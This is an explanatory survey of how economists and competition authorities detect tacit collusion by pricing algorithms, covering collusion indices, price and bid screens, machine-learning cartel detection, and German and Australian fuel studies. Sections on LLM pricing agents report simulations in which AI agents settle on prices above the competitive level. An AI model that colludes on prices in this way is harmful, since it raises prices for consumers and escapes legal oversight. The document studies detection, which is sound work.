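# Empirical methods for detecting tacit algorithmic collusion and their use for AI agents

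## What tacit collusion is and why it is hard to detect

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so. Each firm keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to punish a cut. Economists have had a theory of this since the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with human managers in mind, and interest revived when firms began using software to set prices. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) cites a survey of 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon that identified 500 sellers as users of automated pricing because their prices changed so often and tracked other sellers' prices so closely. Some pricing software follows rules that a person wrote, such as "undercut the cheapest rival by a fixed amount until you reach this floor". Other software learns its own rules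 by trial and error. The worry is that either kind could settle on high prices without any contact between the firms that use it, and that an outsider would struggle to show what had happened.

### Two sellers and a price cut

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) starts with two online sellers of the same books who can see each other's prices. Suppose each can choose a low price or a high one. Each earns 2 if both choose the low price and 4 if both choose the high price. If only one chooses the low price, that seller earns 6 and the other earns 1.

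In a single round, a seller earns more by charging the low price whatever the other seller does. It earns 6 instead of 4 if the other charges the high price, and 2 instead of 1 if the other charges the low price. So both charge the low price and earn 2, although both would have earned 4 if they had charged the high price.

Repetition can remove the temptation to undercut. Suppose each seller charges the high price as long as everyone has done so, and charges the low price forever once anyone has cut. A seller who undercuts now gains 2 this month and loses 2 in every later month. Whether this is profitable depends on the seller's patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit next period. With these numbers, undercutting is profitable only if δ is below one half. If the punishment lasted only one month before sellers returned to the high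 price, a seller who undercut would earn 6 and then 2, instead of 4 and then 4. Any seller who valued next month's profit even slightly less than this month's would then undercut.

Harrington defines collusion as occurring "when firms use strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme". Rivals reward a firm for setting a high price by keeping their own prices high later, and punish it for cutting its price by imposing losses on it. The punishment can be temporary, such as a short price war, even with prices below cost, followed by a return to high prices. But the loss must exceed the gain from the cut, and punishing must be in the rivals' own interest, because no court will enforce the arrangement.

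Some researchers reject such a narrow definition. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, use "algorithmic collusion" for any lasting high prices that learning algorithms produce without human design. They quote an argument that consumers suffer from the prices and not from the strategies behind them. That is plainly right about consumers, but the broader definition is less helpful to whoever has to fix the problem. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from prices that stay high because the software misreads its market.

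### The logit duopoly and the collusion index

Economists use two benchmarks to judge how high a price is. At the Nash price, no firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. The Nash price is usually above cost, because a firm whose product differs slightly from its rival's can charge a margin without losing every customer.

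Much of the simulation research computes these benchmarks in one model market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* and which *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes as the field's standard benchmark. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, and customers may also buy nothing. Firm 1 sells

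q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

and earns (p₁ − c) × q₁. Here a is the quality of the products (2), c the cost of one unit (1), a₀ the appeal of buying nothing (0), and μ (0.25) sets how different the two products seem to customers. Economists call this a logit duopoly. Its Nash price, pN, is 1.473 and its monopoly price, pM, is 1.925.

The collusion index on prices says how far an observed price p has travelled from one benchmark to the other:

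(p − pN) / (pM − pN)

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, had 1,024 pairs of simple learning programs compete on price in this market, and prices settled at 1.775 on average. That average is (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 / 0.452, or 0.67, of the way from 1.473 to 1.925.

Researchers also compute the index on profits, as (π − πN) / (πM − πN), with profits in place of prices. The two versions can differ a good deal for the same outcome, as the demand formula shows if both firms charge the price in question:

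| | Price | Profit per firm | Index on prices | Index on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| Example | 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Monopoly | 1.925 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

Profit hardly changes near the monopoly price, so the last part of a price rise toward it adds little profit. Above the monopoly price, profit falls, which can make the profit index misleading. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) warns that the index turns negative both when prices drop below Nash and when they rise so far above the monopoly price that customers leave. Tran and Yu report an extreme case in which a small, untrained language model had a price index of 13 but earned 13 percent of the Nash profit, so the profit index alone could make it look like a fierce competitor.

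In the same market, if both firms charge 1.775, the most profitable one-round cut is to about 1.60. It raises the cutter's profit from 0.322 to 0.353 and lowers the rival's to 0.228. If the rival then charged the Nash price forever, and the cutter's best reply were to do the same, the cutter would lose 0.099 in every later round. The cut would therefore be profitable only for a firm with a discount factor δ below about 0.24. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.4 for two firms charging the full monopoly price. Their programs had a δ of 0.95, so they were patient enough for such a punishment to deter a cut. Indices of prices or profits cannot show whether the rival would respond to a cut at all.

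### Why a high index proves little

The most common source of error is the cost estimate. Researchers set the cost and the demand curve in a simulation, but an outsider has to estimate them in a real market. If the unit cost in the example were about 1.35 instead of 1, the Nash price would be 1.775, and an outsider who assumed a cost of 1 would report an index of 0.67 for two firms that were competing normally. Shared costs also make prices move together. In Harrington's example, when crude oil prices rise, every petrol station pays a higher wholesale price, and they all raise their own prices by about the same amount at about the same time.

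Rival firms' prices move together even when costs don't change, because a firm that cares only about today's profit will usually lower its price somewhat when a rival does. Tran and Yu calculate that in the logit duopoly, such a firm cuts its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. A correlation between two firms' prices is therefore weak evidence of punishment, since ordinary competition also produces one.

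High prices can also come from bad optimisation. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs produced less than the Nash level, which kept prices up. But they produced even less when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future, and so could not have been deterred by a threat of punishment. Similarly, commercial systems that ignore competitors when estimating demand can underestimate how sensitive customers are to price and charge too much. It is hard to call this collusion in Harrington's sense, since the firm could make more money by cutting its price.

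Shared software is another innocent explanation for similar prices. Two firms that run the same program on similar data will tend to get similar answers, even without any scheme between them.

Colluding firms can also be mistaken for competing ones. When firms cannot see each other's actions clearly, a run of poor sales may look like cheating and set off a price war as punishment, although nobody cheated. Anyone who measured prices during the price war would find a low index even though the firms were colluding.

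### Agreement, tacit collusion and the common supplier

Firms can arrive at high prices through explicit agreement, in which they talk and exchange promises, or through tacit collusion, in which they only watch each other's prices and respond. Software has made another way more common, in which competitors get their prices or price recommendations from the same supplier. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke, with the supplier as the hub. The supplier may be carrying out an agreement among its clients, or it may have sold the same product to several firms that never discussed it.

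Competition law mostly applies to agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. American courts almost always want evidence that the firms communicated. High prices are lawful in themselves, and so is tacit collusion. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, attributes this to problems of proof and remedy. Parallel prices may be each firm's sensible response to the same market, and a judge cannot reasonably order a firm to set prices as if it had no rivals. In proposing how the law should develop, Sethi argues that algorithms ease both problems, because experts can test a program and a court can forbid a particular design without setting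 anyone's prices.

For now, cases about shared pricing software depend on whether competitors agreed with each other. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software at various times over about a decade. It held that separate purchases followed by higher prices did not amount to a violation, but said the hotels would undoubtedly have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the supplier pooled the hotels' confidential data. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*. Three months later another appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino hotels over software from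 the same company. The plaintiffs there had plausibly alleged an agreement between the hotels, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*. California has gone a little further. Since January 2026 its antitrust statute has specifically addressed pricing algorithms that have two or more users and draw on competitors' data. But as the law firm Pillsbury explains, a violation still requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, or one firm coercing another into adopting the algorithm's price.

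### What an investigator can get at

Tacit collusion is hard to detect because a threat that works never has to be carried out. If every firm believes that cutting its price would start a price war, no firm cuts, and the record shows only steady high prices. To tell whether such a threat is keeping prices high, an investigator needs to know what would have happened if a firm had cut its price. How well they can establish this depends on what they have access to.

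Most outsiders have only price histories, and perhaps some data on costs and on who uses which software. They can look for odd patterns, or compare firms before and after they adopt a pricing program. Either way, they have to infer the strategy behind the prices, so the problem described above applies in full. Harrington complained that economists studying human cartels cannot observe what managers are thinking.

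Tacit collusion is much easier to detect for an investigator who has the right to query or rerun the algorithm. The investigator can give it a history in which a rival has just cut its price and see what price it sets, or force a price cut in a copy of the market. Tran and Yu do the latter, which would be impossible if a person set the prices. If two firms both charge 1.81 and one is made to drop to 1.63 in the copy, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 there in the next round while still charging 1.81 in the original.

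Code and training data are the deepest form of access. Harrington, in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, an earlier draft of the same argument, was hopeful because a program's strategy is written down in the algorithm. An investigator can read that strategy directly when a person wrote the rules, but not when the software learned its behaviour. Nazzini and Henderson note that the inner layers of a neural network may have no interpretable meaning, so an expert with the whole program might still have to run it to find out what it does. Training data can at least show which rivals and market conditions the program encountered while learning.

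LLM agents don't fit this scheme well. An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, to choose actions such as prices or bids. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes a typical design, taken from an experiment by Fish and colleagues. In each period, the model receives a text containing its goal, the unit cost, a price ceiling, market results from up to 100 past periods, and the plans it wrote in the previous period. It returns some reasoning, revised plans and a price. It is not given the demand formula, and it can communicate with its rival only through its price. It also needs no training in the market, whereas the learning programs of Calvano and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

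A researcher can rerun such an agent fairly easily by restoring an earlier state, changing a sentence in the plans and seeing what price comes out. Reading its code is much less useful because the code does not contain the pricing rule. The behaviour depends on the model's internal parameters and the wording of the prompt. In Garra's runs, average prices were above the Nash level with one wording and below it with another. A shop that rents its model from a developer can hand over the prompts and written plans, but it does not have the parameters or the training data, so an order against the shop alone would not obtain them.

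## Screening prices and bids for signs of coordination

An investigator who has only a price history can still search it for patterns that colluding firms tend to produce. Competition authorities call this screening. A screen is a statistic computed from market data to identify markets or firms that deserve investigation. It has to be easy to run on hundreds of markets, so authorities mostly apply it to published prices or to firms' bids for public contracts.

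Nearly all experience with screens comes from explicit cartels, whose members meet and agree on prices. Authorities used to find many of these through members who confessed in return for a lighter penalty. According to the OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022), such confessions fell by 64 percent worldwide between 2015 and 2020, which may be one reason authorities have become more interested in finding cartels on their own.

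Investigators could start with markets where few sellers, identical products and steady demand make collusion easy. Harrington and Imhof, in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, are pessimistic about this approach because probably only a small fraction of such markets contain a cartel. They prefer to look at what firms do. They distinguish collusive markers, which are patterns more typical of collusion than of competition, from structural breaks, which are abrupt changes in the pattern of prices, and anomalies, which are patterns that are hard to explain if firms are competing.

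### Steady prices and suspicious gaps

The most obvious marker is a high price, but without a cost estimate or a similar market for comparison, it is easier to measure how much prices move. The coefficient of variation is

CV = s / m

where m is the average price and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far prices typically lie from that average. Collusion tends to lower s and raise m, so it should lower the CV.

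*A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2006) studied a cartel that rigged bids for frozen perch. When the cartel collapsed, the average price fell by 16 percent, from 3.54 to 2.97, and the standard deviation rose from 0.078 to 0.283. The coefficient of variation (CV) of prices therefore more than quadrupled, from 0.022 to 0.095. The CV of costs rose only from 0.158 to 0.221, so costs are unlikely to explain the change. The paper also looked for areas around Louisville, Kentucky, where petrol prices were unusually steady between 1996 and 2002, and found none.

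Harrington and Imhof argue that cartel prices are steady because they are hard to change together. A competing firm changes its price whenever a shift in costs or demand makes that profitable, but a cartel member has to consult the others first, and they may leave the price alone if a change could upset the arrangement. In a cartel for urethane, a chemical product, prices barely moved while the cost of the main input swung widely.

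Collusion does not always steady prices, though. A cartel first has to raise prices and may later go through price wars, and both add to the variance. The OECD paper describes a 2019 study in which Crede tried two variance screens on pasta cartels in Italy and Spain. Neither screen detected the cartels, perhaps because they were short-lived and their prices rose and fell steeply.

Competitive prices can also be steady. In the simulated duopoly of the previous section, costs and demand never change, so the CV is zero whether the two programs settle on the Nash price or the monopoly price. There is also less reason to expect steady prices from colluding firms when software sets them, because programs don't need a meeting to change a price. A pair that had learned to keep prices high could still pass on every change in cost.

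For tenders, investigators compute the CV across the bids for one contract. They also examine the gap between the lowest bid, b₁, and the second lowest, b₂:

percentage difference = (b₂ − b₁) / b₁

relative distance = (b₂ − b₁) / s_L

where s_L is the standard deviation of the losing bids. The relative distance is useful because of how cartels rig tenders. The members choose a winner, and the others submit cover bids, which they intend to lose. To be safe, they keep these well above the winner's bid, but the cover bids often end up close to one another. In a real case that Harrington and Imhof describe, the second-lowest bid was 36,800 above the lowest, while neighbouring losing bids were only 3,561 to 6,141 apart. The relative distance was 4.97. This marker has no obvious counterpart in the posted prices of online shops, where nobody needs to arrange for a particular seller to win.

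### Correlation after removing costs

Shared costs make rivals' prices move together, so economists first predict each firm's price or bid from its circumstances. They then check whether the unexplained parts, called residuals, are correlated between firms.

Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, applied a well-known version of this test, devised by Bajari and Ye, to a road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino. They predicted each bid from the firm's distance to the site, the amount of work it already had, and the smallest distance and workload among its rivals, with adjustments for the firm and the contract. For each pair of firms that had bid in at least five of the same tenders, they calculated the correlation ρ between the residuals, and then

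t = ρ × √((T − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

where T is the number of tenders in which both firms bid. The further t is from zero, the less likely it is that the correlation arose by chance. One pair had a correlation of −0.59 over 38 tenders, which gives a t of about −4.4. Chance alone would produce a value that extreme only about once in 10,000 times.

The members of this cartel had a written agreement, met every week and rigged virtually every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. Yet the test flagged only 17 of 103 pairs. About five would have crossed the threshold by chance, and only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The cartel mostly gave contracts to the firms with the lowest costs, such as those nearest the site, and the other members calculated their cover bids from their real costs. The bids therefore varied with costs much as competitive bids would, although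 by the researchers' estimates the cartel raised prices by at least 45 percent. Imhof and colleagues believe that simpler screens, such as the CV, would probably have caught the cartel. In an earlier study, Imhof had found that bids varied less during the cartel, but he already knew its dates.

The residual test is best suited to sealed bids, because firms that cannot see each other's bids cannot respond to them without colluding. Online sellers can see and respond to each other's prices even when they are competing, so their residuals would be correlated without collusion. A shared cost that the investigator left out would also make residuals correlated, and a language model shared by several bidders might too.

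### Structural breaks and anomalies

Mexico's social security institute used to buy generic drugs by tender, and for years the prices of insulin and calcium were high and nearly the same from one tender to the next. After a new competitor entered, the prices fell sharply and began to vary. Harrington and Imhof think that a simple plot of these prices would have justified an investigation. They expect the end of a cartel to be easier to spot than its beginning, since members can phase in price increases but lose control of prices when the cartel collapses.

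Some breaks are harder to see. In the pasta study, Crede estimated how prices depended on production costs and demand, then searched for shifts that these could not explain. This method identified the Italian and Spanish cartels that the variance screens had missed, and found no cartel in France, where none was known. Any lasting change in costs or demand that the model omits can still distort the results. Economists also look for breaks around the time firms adopt pricing software, as in the fuel studies of the next section.

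An anomaly can be useful even before anyone knows its cause. Chassang and colleagues examined thousands of Japanese public works auctions, in which the lowest bid won. They subtracted the lowest rival bid from each firm's own bid and divided the result by the highest bid the buyer would accept. The most common result was about 0.02, meaning the firm lost by 2 percent of that maximum. Larger wins and losses were progressively rarer, as one would expect, but firms also hardly ever won or lost by a tiny margin.

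This is odd behaviour for competing firms. If a winner knew that the next bid was almost never close to its own, it could bid slightly more, still win, and earn more from the contract. A cartel would explain the gap, because its members keep their cover bids well above the winner's bid. Harrington and Imhof give another example, from the time when Nasdaq dealers quoted stock prices in eighths of a dollar. The dealers avoided odd eighths, which was a simple rule for keeping their margins high.

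### Screens trained on known cartels

No single marker works everywhere, so researchers have used machine learning to combine many of them. They take tenders from markets where an authority has proved a cartel, and label each tender collusive or competitive depending on whether the cartel was active at the time. They train a program on most of these tenders to predict the label from the markers, then test it on the rest. Huber and Imhof correctly classified 84 percent of 584 Swiss tenders. Later programs that classified groups of firms instead of single tenders reached about 90 percent accuracy in Switzerland and Italy and 94 percent in Japan.

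The programs do worse when researchers train them in one country and test them in another. Between Switzerland and Japan, one common method correctly classified only 57 to 62 percent of cases, although a combination of several methods reached 82 to 87 percent. Collusion lowered the CV of bids in both countries, but from very different levels. The average CV was 3.38 percent for colluding Swiss firms and 3.19 percent for competing Japanese firms. A cut-off that separated colluding from competing firms in Japan would therefore misclassify a typical Swiss cartel as competitive.

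Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, tried to improve this by linking tenders that had many bidders in common and took place at about the same time. Their neural network could then use the markers of neighbouring tenders when it classified each one. They trained it on every market except one, tested it on the market they had left out, and repeated this for each market in turn. They compared its average accuracy with that of an older method that used the markers of each tender alone:

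| Markets | Graph network | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Eight in Switzerland and Japan | 91% | 76% |
| Eleven, adding Brazil, Finland and Sweden | 84% | 74% |

The 91 percent somewhat overstates the network's accuracy because it comes from the best of more than thirty settings, which the researchers compared on the same markets they used for testing. The other settings averaged 79 to 90 percent. The network also failed on a cartel that supplied milk to schools in Ohio, catching only 44 of 200 collusive tenders (22 percent) and wrongly flagging 186 of 692 competitive ones (27 percent). Most of these tenders had only three bids, and some cartel members may have stayed out of a tender instead of submitting a cover bid.

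Tacit collusion is harder to detect this way because almost no labelled cases exist to train on. The labels come from investigations and court decisions, and tacit collusion is lawful in most jurisdictions, so authorities rarely have reason to establish when it began and ended. The existing programs have also learned partly from cover bids, which firms coordinate by talking to each other, so they may be detecting the effects of those conversations rather than of high prices as such. Researchers could produce labelled examples in simulated markets, but if a program trained on Swiss data struggles with Japanese data, one trained on simulations may well struggle with real markets.

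### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose that firms collude in 20 of 1,000 markets, and that a screen catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Competing | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged markets, about one in four, have collusion. The screen classifies 947 of the 1,000 markets correctly, but a screen that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly. The published accuracy figures are therefore hard to apply to a real search. About 60 percent of the tenders in the eight Swiss and Japanese markets above were collusive, far more than an authority should expect when it screens a whole economy.

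A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is also realistic. When Imhof and colleagues ran their network on 1,245 road contracts in California, where nobody has uncovered a cartel, it flagged 78 of them, or 6 percent. Similarly, the automated system used by Korea's competition authority gave so many tenders high scores that officials struggled to choose which ones to investigate.

An authority can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a market, but it will then miss more collusion. If a stricter screen caught half of the colluding markets and flagged 1 percent of the others, it would give 10 true alarms and about 10 false ones. Running a second screen on the 65 markets flagged by the first could work better. If the second screen had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were unrelated to the first screen's, about 13 colluding markets and only two or three competing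 ones would remain flagged. In practice the errors are often related. For example, a market with unusually steady costs could look suspicious on several measures of price variation.

### What a screen can justify

A one-in-four chance of collusion can be a good reason to look more closely, especially if the next step takes little effort. The Swiss competition authority looked more closely at tenders in the district of See-Gaster, where the CV and the relative distance were inconclusive at first. It picked out the most suspicious tenders, checked whether the same firms kept bidding in them, and looked for signs that these firms were taking turns winning. Based on the results, it opened an investigation in 2013 and later fined eight firms. In Brazil, screening results helped persuade a judge to authorise raids on 14 companies, after officials noticed that two supposed competitors had given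 the same email address.

A screen alone is rarely enough to establish that firms broke the law. The OECD paper explains that the same prices may result from an agreement, tacit collusion or coincidence, and that most jurisdictions want direct evidence of coordination in a cartel case. The Mexican drug case is an exception. Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a decision that rested mainly on identical prices, rotating winners and converging market shares, although the authority also had evidence that the companies had been in contact.

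A screen also cannot establish tacit collusion in the economic sense, because it cannot show whether a rival would have punished a price cut. When the suspects are people, an investigator can follow up by searching for messages or finding a cartel member who will confess. In South Africa, a screen of the cement industry prompted a raid, which led cartel members to confess. But two pricing programs that have never exchanged a message leave no such evidence.

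## Measuring the effect of pricing software in retail fuel

Even if pricing programs never exchange messages, their effect may be detectable as a change in prices when firms start using them. Economists have looked for such changes mainly in retail fuel, where the data are unusually good. Petrol of a given grade is nearly the same at every station, so quality explains little of the difference in prices. Wholesale prices are available daily, so researchers can calculate a station's margin, which is the retail price minus tax and the wholesale cost. Big chains may pay less than the listed wholesale price, but such discounts matter little for measuring how margins change over time. Some governments also require stations to report all their prices, as Western Australia has done since 2001 and Germany since 2013.

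### How petrol companies in Perth learned to coordinate

Companies can coordinate in such a market without software. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) analysed 1.6 million daily prices from 687 stations in Perth, Western Australia, between 2001 and the start of 2015. Fuelwatch, a state scheme, requires every station to submit its next day's price by 2 pm and keep that price for 24 hours. The companies therefore choose their prices simultaneously and can afterwards see all their rivals' prices online.

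Fuel prices in Perth move in cycles. Most stations raise their price sharply, by 11 cents a litre on average, and then lower it a little each day until the next jump. Before April 2009 the jumps could come on any day of the week, and a chain's average cycle lasted from 7 to 35 days. By mid-2010 nearly all jumps came on Thursdays, and most stations cut their prices by exactly 2 cents a day between jumps. Byrne and de Roos call the Thursday jumps and 2-cent cuts focal points, which are obvious choices that firms can settle on without discussing them.

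BP, the largest chain, did the most to establish these pricing patterns. Going first is costly under Fuelwatch because a station that raises its price a day before its rivals must keep the higher price for 24 hours. From April 2009, BP raised its prices on Wednesdays and the other chains followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex moved its increase to Fridays, and the chains other than BP did the same. BP kept raising its prices on Wednesdays for four months, which left it 10 to 15 percent more expensive than its rivals for two days every week. It then switched to Fridays as well, and the cycle became unstable.

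In one week of March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday price jump and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised prices on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with some of its stations. About ten weeks later BP skipped Wednesday again. Caltex joined it on Thursday, but Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday, so they evidently still needed BP to go first. BP tried this five more times, and Woolworths and Coles began to join in. In August 2012 BP stopped leading, and from then until the data end, the chains raised their prices on the same day without a signal.

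Perth's average margin was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards, but margins were also rising in other Australian cities. Relative to those cities, Perth's margin rose by 3.49 cents (64 percent) if the comparison starts in April 2009, but by only 1 cent (19 percent) if it starts in 2003.

Byrne and de Roos also traced how the two habits raised margins. While BP was leading, rivals' median price on Thursday matched BP's Wednesday price in at least 90 percent of weeks, so BP could raise prices across the city by raising its own. Its Wednesday margin rose from 14.2 to 17 cents between March 2010 and July 2012. The fixed cuts also limited undercutting. Prices had previously fallen until they were close to cost, but now they fell by 12 cents and rose again on Thursday whether or not they were close to cost.

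Changes in costs or demand are unlikely to explain Thursday jumps and cuts of exactly 2 cents, so the pattern is strong evidence of coordination, but it is weaker evidence of enforcement. Byrne and de Roos cite an estimate that a 1 percent price cut raises a station's daily sales by about 20 percent, so the incentive to undercut must have been large, but they did not measure what a chain would have lost by undercutting. They also could not rule out phone calls between the companies. A screen for unusually steady prices would probably have missed the episode, since daily margins varied slightly more after March 2010 than before.

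Pricing software plays no part in this account, so managers may be responsible even when margins rise after firms adopt software. Such coordination can also take years to develop. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes another transition in retail fuel that lasted five years, during which companies used their prices to bargain over how to share the profits and fought several kinds of price war.

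### Finding the German stations that adopted software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to measure how widespread adoption of pricing software affects competition. It covers German petrol stations from 2016 to 2018. According to the trade press, software that used machine learning became widely available there in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought it, so the researchers inferred this from the stations' prices.

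Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in several markers of pricing behaviour. Their working paper (2021) used three: the number of price changes a day, their average size, and how quickly a station responded to a rival's price change. The published version used four, dropping the size of price changes and adding responses to crude oil prices and to the weather, according to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023).

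For each station and marker, the researchers ran a Quandt likelihood-ratio test, which searches for a structural break when its date is unknown. Take a station's average number of price changes a day, measured weekly. The test picks a week, τ, and checks whether separate averages before and after τ fit the data much better than a single average for the whole period. In the simplest version it computes

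F(τ) = (S₀ − S₁(τ)) / (S₁(τ) / (T − 2))

where S₀ is the sum of squared deviations from the single average, S₁(τ) is the sum of squared deviations from the two separate averages, and T is the number of weeks. The test repeats this for every week in a window and keeps the week with the largest F.

Suppose a station's weekly figure normally has a standard deviation of 1, and its average rises by 0.5 after week 60 of 100. F at week 60 would be about 5.9. If an investigator knew the date in advance, any value above about 3.9 would be significant at the 5 percent level. But an investigator who searches for the date uses the largest of many F values, which is often high by chance. The threshold is therefore about 8.7, and the test would not detect this shift.

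A break in one marker can have many causes, such as a new manager. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if the most likely break dates of at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this condition in the working paper and about 20 percent in the published version.

Some stations could meet the criterion by coincidence. If three markers broke at unrelated times over two years, the chance of at least two breaks falling within four weeks of each other would be nearly one in four. But coincidences would be spread over the whole period, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was supposedly arriving. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of them, though something else may have changed how stations set prices that summer.

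### From adoption to margins

Knowing who adopted is not enough, because stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. The researchers started with the equation

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + αₜ + βDᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is the margin of station i in month t, and Dᵢₜ is 1 if the station has adopted and 0 if not. The terms αᵢ and αₜ absorb lasting differences between stations and changes that affect all stations in a given month, and Xᵢₜ includes local conditions such as the number of competitors. The effect of adoption is β. But if better managers are both quicker to adopt and better at raising profits, β will include some of the effect of good management.

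To deal with this, the researchers used an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted. Fuel brands often help their stations pay for new technology, as Mobil did with electronic payment in the 1990s, so a station might adopt because of a decision at headquarters unrelated to its own management or neighbourhood.

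A higher margin would still not show that competition had weakened, since the software might just predict demand better. But better predictions should also help a station with no competitors nearby, so the researchers looked at local monopolies separately. They also compared markets with two or three stations by whether none, some or all of the stations had adopted the software.

The published figures below come from Clark and Ershov's summary and from Friberg's (2024) study for the Swedish Competition Authority, *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*.

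| | 2021 working paper | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Markers of adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Definition of a local market | Postcode | Driving time |
| Average rise in margin after adoption | 9% | 15% |
| Rise where all stations adopted | 38% (two stations) | 36% (two or three stations) |
| Rise where only some adopted | None | None |
| Rise for local monopolies | Not significant | None |

An earlier draft, listed under Assad, put the rise at 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software. The estimated size of the effect has changed considerably between versions, but the pattern across markets has not. A large percentage rise in margin is a small rise in the pump price, because the average margin was only 8.3 cents on a litre that cost €1.36. In the working paper, prices rose by 4 cents, or about 3 percent, where both stations adopted.

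In the working paper, margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and in the published version the full effect took more than a year to appear. Stations in these markets also became more likely to follow a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

### How far to trust the German result

Randomly misclassifying which stations adopted the software makes the effect look smaller in a simple comparison of adopters with other stations, because it mixes the two groups, but it can exaggerate the effect when the estimate uses an instrument. That estimate is roughly the change in margins associated with a brand's adoption, divided by the change in measured adoption. If the break test mislabelled one in ten adopters and one in ten non-adopters at random, the change in measured adoption would be 20 percent too small, and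 the estimated effect would be 25 percent too large.

Some errors in identifying adopters may not be random. A station without software may change its prices more often because its neighbour has started to, and both would then look like adopters. Assad and colleagues reply that they found many markets with only one adopter, so this does not happen automatically. A gradual change can also look like a sudden break. *Competition in the road fuel sector* (Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis, 2024) reports that German stations changed their prices once or twice a day when the public price database began and now change them up to about 20 times a day. The date when the software arrived is also uncertain. The German trade magazine *Tankstop* reported that software from a Danish company, a2i, had been available since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany.

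The instrument is open to doubt because a chain's headquarters may make other changes when it introduces software, such as taking over pricing decisions from its stations and aiming for higher margins. The instrument also comes from the same break tests, so a chain that only reorganised its pricing in 2017 could be mistaken for one that had adopted software.

In the working paper, Assad and colleagues checked their results by replacing each station's brand with a random one, and the effect disappeared. This makes a nationwide trend an unlikely explanation but doesn't exclude other changes within a brand. The main results held when they left out Shell, which had promised in 2015 to match nearby prices for its loyalty-card holders. They found somewhat larger effects when they used local broadband, which the software needs, as an alternative instrument. But their broadband data couldn't distinguish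 two stations in the same postcode, so the estimate for two-station markets, the most important one for collusion, depends entirely on the brand-based instrument.

The comparison with monopoly stations is also less decisive than it looks. When markets were defined by postcode, 2,094 stations had no competitor, but only 526 had none when markets were defined by driving time. If those 526 adopted the software at the average rate, only about a hundred used it, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

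I find the case for weaker competition fairly good all the same.

Margins rose only in small markets where every station had changed its behaviour. Better management or better forecasts would not obviously produce that pattern.

### Learned collusion and simpler explanations

Pricing software can weaken competition without learning to collude. Friberg points out that Assad and colleagues could not observe what kind of software the stations used, and that much of it may have followed fixed rules. A programmer can easily write a rule that matches any price cut within minutes. A station that cut its price would then win extra customers only for those minutes, so it would have little reason to cut.

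Friberg shows why speed matters with a small example. Suppose each firm earns 3 per period while prices are high and 1 after cooperation collapses, and a firm that undercuts earns 5 before its rival responds. Undercutting is unprofitable if the discount factor δ is at least

(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

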